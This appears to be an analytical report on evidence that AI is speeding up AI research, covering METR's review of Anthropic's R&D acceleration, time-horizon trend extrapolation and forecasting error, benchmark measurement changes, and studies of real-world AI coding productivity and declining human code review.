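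The best evidence against a one-off jump comes from the models after Mythos, which made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone could reasonably suggest a single step followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. But there are only three of these models, over a few months. 80,000 Hours reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

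### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR describes this guess as substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

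Some of the public evidence comes from employees. One told METR that researchers used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI now lets them try many more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and Bloom and colleagues' equation gives a reason to check for that cause. In informal Slack polls, staff said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence.

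Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, progress could be only about twice as fast. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast. Training runs still take weeks, and someone still has to decide which results matter. METR heard that AI mainly assists researchers and makes few important contributions on its own, although staff described early signs of more independent work.

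The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But several things changed at once, as with the general speed-up of 2024, so the case for 80% depends largely on evidence that METR has seen but that isn't available to readers.

METR gives reasons why its estimate of the overall acceleration might be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because the AECI has sometimes understated real-world effects. For example, AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not begun to rise much faster, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

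### Redactions and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which growth accounting would need, as well as details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on missing evidence.

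Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, as METR itself says. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It noted that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

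Anthropic has reason to measure the pace because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. Its public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a sustained doubling.

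The private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa writes that it gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic, Brinsa adds, thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators from the private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

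80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic concluded in a later version of its IPO filing that it has crossed the line, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The change from "not yet" to "crossed" sounds more dramatic than the figures behind it, because the AECI's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish a speed-up of 1.97 from one of 2.

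## What extending a trend can establish

Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its threshold partly because of what it expects from its next models. Such expectations extend a past trend and assume that the measure will keep its meaning, the trend will keep its shape and the trend's causes will continue.

### What an extrapolation assumes

Forecasters often extend the trend in METR's time horizon. AI Futures has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In spring 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. If the horizon doubles every d days, a 16-hour horizon grows to 16 × 2^(t/d) hours after t days.

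METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 275 hours | 4,700 hours |
| 196 days | 58 hours | 210 hours |

A 275-hour task takes about seven weeks of full-time work, and a 58-hour task takes about a week and a half. After two years, one forecast is 22 times the other, although they differ only in how far back the trend starts.

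These forecasts apply only to tasks like METR's, which are mostly software tasks with clear scoring. On other work the horizon can be much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeeded at 46% of research tasks in October that would take a person two to four hours. A 275-hour horizon on METR's tasks would therefore not mean that a model could do a researcher's job for seven weeks.

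The causes of a trend can also weaken. For example, developers can keep moving compute into reinforcement learning only until it takes up most of their budget. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during its assessment.

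### How errors grow with distance

Economists have tested this kind of forecast on older technologies, many of which become cheaper at a roughly steady percentage rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K.

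In this random walk model, shocks are permanent. If solar panels turn out 10% cheaper than expected this year, the forecast for every later year falls by 10% too. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line would instead expect prices to return to the line. Similarly, if an AI model scores far above the trend, a random walk permanently raises the forecast, while a trend line implies slower progress for a while afterwards.

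To forecast τ years ahead, one starts from the latest cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. If the estimate comes from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of K², is:

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, because a small error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. The first fraction corrects for having to estimate K from the same few data points. Taking the square root gives the typical error as a multiple of K:

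| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 6.7 |

If K is 0.1, meaning that yearly cost changes typically differ from the expected change by about 10%, a ten-year forecast based on five past changes will typically be off by a factor of 2.2. With 20 past changes, it will typically be off by a factor of 1.5.

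Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They went back to each year in the records and used only the five most recent changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. After scaling, the errors for all the technologies followed roughly the same distribution. The researchers had to account for the tendency of unusually good years to follow each other, which makes long-range errors larger than the formula above implies.

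For this test, the researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which technologies to drop. The results therefore show only how well the method works for technologies whose costs ended up falling.

Faster-improving technologies were also less predictable. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows by 1.29 logarithmic units a year, which would imply a K of about 1. With six years of data, a one-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of four, so the 58-hour forecast would have a range of about 14 to 230 hours. This is only a rough guide, because the relationship comes from data on costs, and even the fastest-improving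 technology in the data, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 units a year.

Knowing a cause of the trend may not improve the forecast much. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from the number of units produced so far, not from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that this made forecasts only slightly more accurate, and that both methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. If production grows at a steady rate, the two methods give the same forecast. Similarly, as long as training compute keeps growing at the same rate, forecasting AI progress from compute should give much the same answer as forecasting it from the date.

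### Exponential or S-shaped growth

Exponential growth may also be the first part of an S-shaped curve, which steepens until its inflection point and then levels off towards a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Their curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, which would mean that growth had already stopped accelerating.

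Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the S-curve because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves. By their measure, missing a three-hour horizon by 30 minutes counts 25 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by six minutes, although the second miss is far larger in percentage terms. A few recent models therefore largely determine the fit. The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

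An S-curve far below its ceiling is almost exactly exponential, so early data cannot distinguish it from an exponential curve. In the example below, both curves start at 1 and initially double each period, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |

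After five periods, the exponential and the S-curve differ by 3%. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to reveal a difference that small. Even at the inflection point, around period 10, the S-curve is one doubling behind the exponential. A forecaster could choose a ceiling of 10,000 or 100,000 and fit the early data equally well.

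Later results count against the June 2025 inflection point. An S-curve of this kind reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR horizons of 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, both released around then, which implies a ceiling of three to four hours. METR's revised test in January 2026 gave higher values, raising GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes. Scaling the ceiling by the same ratio would put it at five to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Mythos Preview reached at least 16. The wide interval for Opus 4.6 leaves some doubt about its result, but the two results together make such a low ceiling very unlikely.

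The original exponential was also wrong. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, that rate would have given 3.3 hours a year later, but METR measured 12. METR had also noted that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, which would have given between 5 and 16 hours, but only six models supported that faster rate at the time.

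Ge and colleagues also propose modeling the horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. They estimate that basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The product can look exponential for a long time if researchers keep finding new methods, each with its own S-curve, but it levels off if they stop.

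This version is harder to test. A doubling time calculated from several years of models would barely change if growth had slowed only since June. Continued rapid growth would not refute the general idea either, because a later breakthrough would add another S-curve and postpone the plateau. A long period without major new methods would be a better test, because the horizon should stop growing during that period if the idea is right.

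### When the measure changes

Forecasts also depend on whether the old and new measurements are comparable. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. He audited the data instead, using 62 selected AI systems and evidence up to August 12, 2026.

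Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, so these data provide only seven points for relating the two. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a compute estimate, and none of those eight was released in 2026.

METR's time horizon programme also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results, or 73%. If METR's tasks suit one type of model, that bias would affect all 52, so they do not confirm one another as 52 independent studies would. The percentage partly reflects Costa's choice of systems, many of which he selected for an analysis of compute and horizons, so it does not describe AI evaluation as a whole.

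Costa compared the logarithms of the horizons for seven models measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test, and found a slope of 1.21. The slope would have been 1 if the new version had multiplied every horizon by the same factor. Instead, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Models that doubled their horizon every seven months on the old version would appear to double it every 5.8 months on the new one, without having improved any faster.

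Seven models are too few for a precise answer. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.02 to 1.39, which corresponds to doubling times from 6.9 down to 5.0 months. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 31 models tested on both versions. METR did not retest models from before 2023 on the new version, so its 196-day trend combines results from both versions.

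Version 1.1 also had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. According to METR, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The best models had nearly saturated the test, so METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

Errors in the human completion times affect the time horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated METR's calculations with different assumptions about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's length by the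 same factor raises or lowers the whole trend without changing the doubling time. If the doubling time is four months, a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by less than five months.

The main danger is an error that grows with task length. If METR hired more skilled people for harder tasks, those people may have finished unusually quickly, which would make the hardest tasks look too short and flatten the trend. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

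METR updated its measurements on November 20, 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models did worse when a task required judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would reach about 160 hours after a year, compared with 275 hours at the 89-day rate. The slower rate doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the tasks changed too.

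### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts with dates and numbers show how these problems affect real predictions. Some have been too slow and others too fast.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, 2025 | 3.3-hour horizon by February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by August 2025 | About 75% |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025 | About four hours in early 2026 |
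| Cotra, January 2026 | 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | At least 16 hours by spring |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | AI research 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast | About twice as fast at Anthropic |

The size of a forecast's error depends on whether we measure it in hours or months. Extending METR's trend to February 2026 gave a time horizon that was too low by a factor of 3.6. The trend would have reached the actual figure of 12 hours in about March 2027, 13 months late.

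*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. One of its forecasts was that the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In August 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, and a commenter on tdo's thread called this strong evidence against the forecast, which required four hours by the end of the year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's horizon at four hours in early 2026. The forecast therefore turned out to be only a few months early, although METR's new version may account for some of the apparent catching up.

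The SWE-bench forecast missed by more. It predicted a score of 85%, but the best score in early 2026 was still 80.9%. Some of the benchmark's problems were faulty, though, and a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%. The 85% target was therefore a poor test of whether AI was improving as quickly as the scenario predicted.

*AI 2027* may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and Mowshowitz calculates that this happened several months earlier than in the scenario. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of Greenblatt's range only just reaches the bottom of METR's.

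The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects AI research to accelerate dramatically in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The event hasn't happened yet, so his return to the scenario's original date doesn't show that the date was right. Naam argues that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google.

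*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly a careful forecast can look out of date. In January, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March 5, METR had measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. The forecast may still prove roughly right, because METR's old test could not measure horizons much beyond 16 hours.

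Asking experts is the most common alternative to extending a trend, but experts can also be consistently wrong in one direction. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. They recommend using trend forecasts alongside expert opinion, partly because a fixed statistical method's past accuracy is easier to check.

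## Evidence from real work

Forecasts of the time horizon, whether from a trend line or from experts, predict how well AI systems will do on METR's tasks. Those tasks resemble some kinds of paid work, but nobody needs the results. Software development offers the best evidence on whether better scores carry over to work that people need, because programmers record every change they make.

The most quoted figures are shares of code written by AI. Google says that AI writes 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged (added to the shared code that a product runs on) in May 2026. Neither figure measures how much more software the company produces. If a team used to write 100 lines a day, Claude's share would be 80% whether it now wrote 80 of those lines, leaving output unchanged, or added 400 lines to the team's 100, making output five times as large.

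Estimates from outside the companies are lower. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million code changes by 170,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. Their data are older than the companies' figures and cover a much wider range of developers, and the program may miss AI-written code that someone has since edited.

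### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much of the extra code turns into finished products. It used GitHub activity and AI-use records from more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Interactive agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

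The gains shrank at each later stage. The table combines figures from LeadDev, a trade publication, and MIT Sloan.

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge a change) | 65% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 20% (LeadDev) or 30% (MIT Sloan) |

Developers would appear eight times as productive if measured by lines of code, but only modestly more productive if measured by releases. Releases may understate the gain because each one can contain more work. If commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, the average release contains over twice as many commits as before. But agents may also save their work in smaller steps, which would raise the number of commits without adding anything to the product.

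Demirer and colleagues also checked four major app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. Total use is hard to raise, because people have limited time for apps and a good new app mostly takes users from others. Even so, users do not seem to be getting anything close to a 180% increase in useful software.

### Why output lags behind code

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another: at zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean easier replacement. A standard formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is:

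Output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here A is AI effort and H is human effort, and both start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration. If AI effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. If AI effort rose to 2.8 times its starting level and human effort doubled, output would be about 2.3 times its starting level.

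Code review is one of these human steps. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed a company with a "2x" mandate. At the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer there made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests before the change, people reviewed 89 and skipped 11. Afterwards there were about 180, of which people reviewed 122 and skipped 58. The human reviewers did not become faster, and the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review.

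The extra code was not obviously worse. Each developer made only 1.4 times as many reverts (changes that undo an earlier one), so the number of reverts per pull request fell. However, faults that reviewers miss may take months to appear, so the reverts up to April could understate the damage. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, though developers may have used AI for more complicated changes.

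Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, among contributors with strong signs of automation, the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% later. In projects that were active throughout, the share fell only to 40%, so part of the drop came from newer projects entering the data. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment.

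Other things also limit a research company's progress, such as the computing power available for experiments. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the running time of OpenAI's agents rose elevenfold, from half a workday to 5.7 workdays per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, its best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures for the field since late 2024.

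This comparison is loose, because most of the extra agent work probably came too late to affect the models in the index. Agents also seem to help in ways the index would not capture. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has dropped this year, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

### Trials with developers

Comparing people who adopt AI with people who don't leaves some doubt about cause, since keen developers may adopt it first. METR avoided this problem in a 2025 randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

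The trial used tools from early 2025, before agents could work alone for hours, and developers who know a project well have less to gain from help. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed remains more relevant, because it does not depend on how good the tools are. In a later METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that gain, and the developers' misjudgement in its own trial is a good one.

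Repeating the trial has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers who kept work out of a follow-up study because they expected AI to speed it up. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time, but the study will find no saving if the developer leaves out every task that AI would speed up.

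Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes time per task misleading. Someone who supervises four agents on four two-hour tasks may finish them all in two hours, although each took as long as before. METR is changing the design of its studies, and one alternative is to automatically analyse the records of agents' work.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' internal records avoid the problem of recruiting volunteers, because staff already use agents all day on work they need done. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed figures, uses an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and groups tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October 2026, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

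Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* groups the work more broadly and gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

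Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting the models' ECI scores into METR's measure gives predicted 80% time horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Google published figures for only one period, so its growth can't be calculated.

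Naam's conclusion about growth depends on his choice of 80%. The table below applies METR's equation for the time horizon to OpenAI's success rates. It treats the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the midpoints of their ranges on a log scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
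| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months but still fast. At 80% success, it barely changed. These figures are rough because each column comes from two success rates, and the 80% values extrapolate the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Still, they show how the same data can support both sides of the dispute.

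The two horizons can diverge if some requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as unclear instructions or a broken tool. Suppose 15% of requests would fail however good the model was. To complete 80% of all requests, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest, so its 80% horizon would stay short even as it became much better at long tasks. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for such failures, and says his overall conclusions hardly change.

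### What the two kinds of task measure

Some of the 33-fold gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, while someone who works on it every day can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers' speed, a ten-hour task by METR's measure might count as one hour at OpenAI. Dividing by ten would leave 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold gaps. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that would put real work six or seven months behind the benchmark instead of about a year and a half. Ten is the top of the range, though, so the true gap is probably larger.

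The tasks themselves help explain the remaining gap. Transformer lists several differences from real work that METR acknowledges. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. Agents don't have to work with other agents, they rarely have to economise on a limited resource, and their mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A researcher's request at OpenAI can differ from the tasks in all these ways. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that METR updates its tasks without rigid selection criteria, so they are not a representative sample of any particular job.

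A gap this large between kinds of work is not unusual. METR has found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A nine-hour horizon on one set of tasks and a 16-minute horizon on another can therefore both be correct. But it is a mistake to use the nine-hour figure to predict how much of a researcher's job an agent can take over.

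OpenAI's figures also have weaknesses. The classifier can make mistakes, and OpenAI's September report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which raises the success rate if agents do worst on work that is hard to judge. That report also counted tasks where a person had stepped in to help, which happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Its figures are therefore not comparable with November's, which count tasks that agents completed alone. OpenAI also hasn't published how often its own researchers would succeed at the same requests in the estimated time. If they succeeded only 70% of the time, an agent's 46% would look much better.

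### Whether better models get harder tasks

Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as the models improve, so the overall success rate can fall even when a new model is better at every kind of task. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and four-fifths of the tasks are easy. Their overall success rate is 50%. A better model then succeeds at 75% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, so staff trust it with harder work and the share of easy tasks falls to two-fifths. The overall rate falls to 48%.

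Success rates can also rise without a better model if people delegate easier tasks. If agents consistently succeeded on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, raising the share of easy tasks from 26% to 72% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%. Researchers could therefore have produced all of OpenAI's improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks by learning which tasks agents do well and delegating more of them. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may have affected its results.

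The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would hide improvement. It also found that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring training runs had grown especially fast. That shift would exaggerate improvement, because these are the two kinds of work with success rates above 70%. Sorting tasks by length solves only part of the problem, because a three-hour monitoring task may be much easier for an agent than a three-hour programming task.

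OpenAI could settle the question by giving its October model the tasks that staff assigned in March, or by reporting monthly success rates for each kind of work so that readers could calculate the overall rate for a constant mix. Without such figures, the doubling is decent evidence that agents have become more useful to OpenAI's staff but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

### Research and judgement

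The hardest work to measure is also the hardest to train for, because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result. In research, it may take months to learn whether a direction was a good one. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the main ideas behind its recent models, although some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas with an agent.

Agents can struggle with open-ended research even when the result is easy to check. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speedup. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 gained about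 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4%. This comparison is unfair to the agents if improvements are harder to find now than they were on average in the past. METR also calculated an expenditure horizon for each of the six models, which is the budget at which people and the model achieve equal gains. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, but that many were not very original.

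METR's update of November 20 included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, a job that METR's own researchers do. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, which drew on a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The same update found that models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rates models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year ago the best models were "clearly below the bar". The ratings are more sensitive than a count of useful designs, which would have stayed at zero over that year, but they depend on the opinions of a small group of researchers. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.
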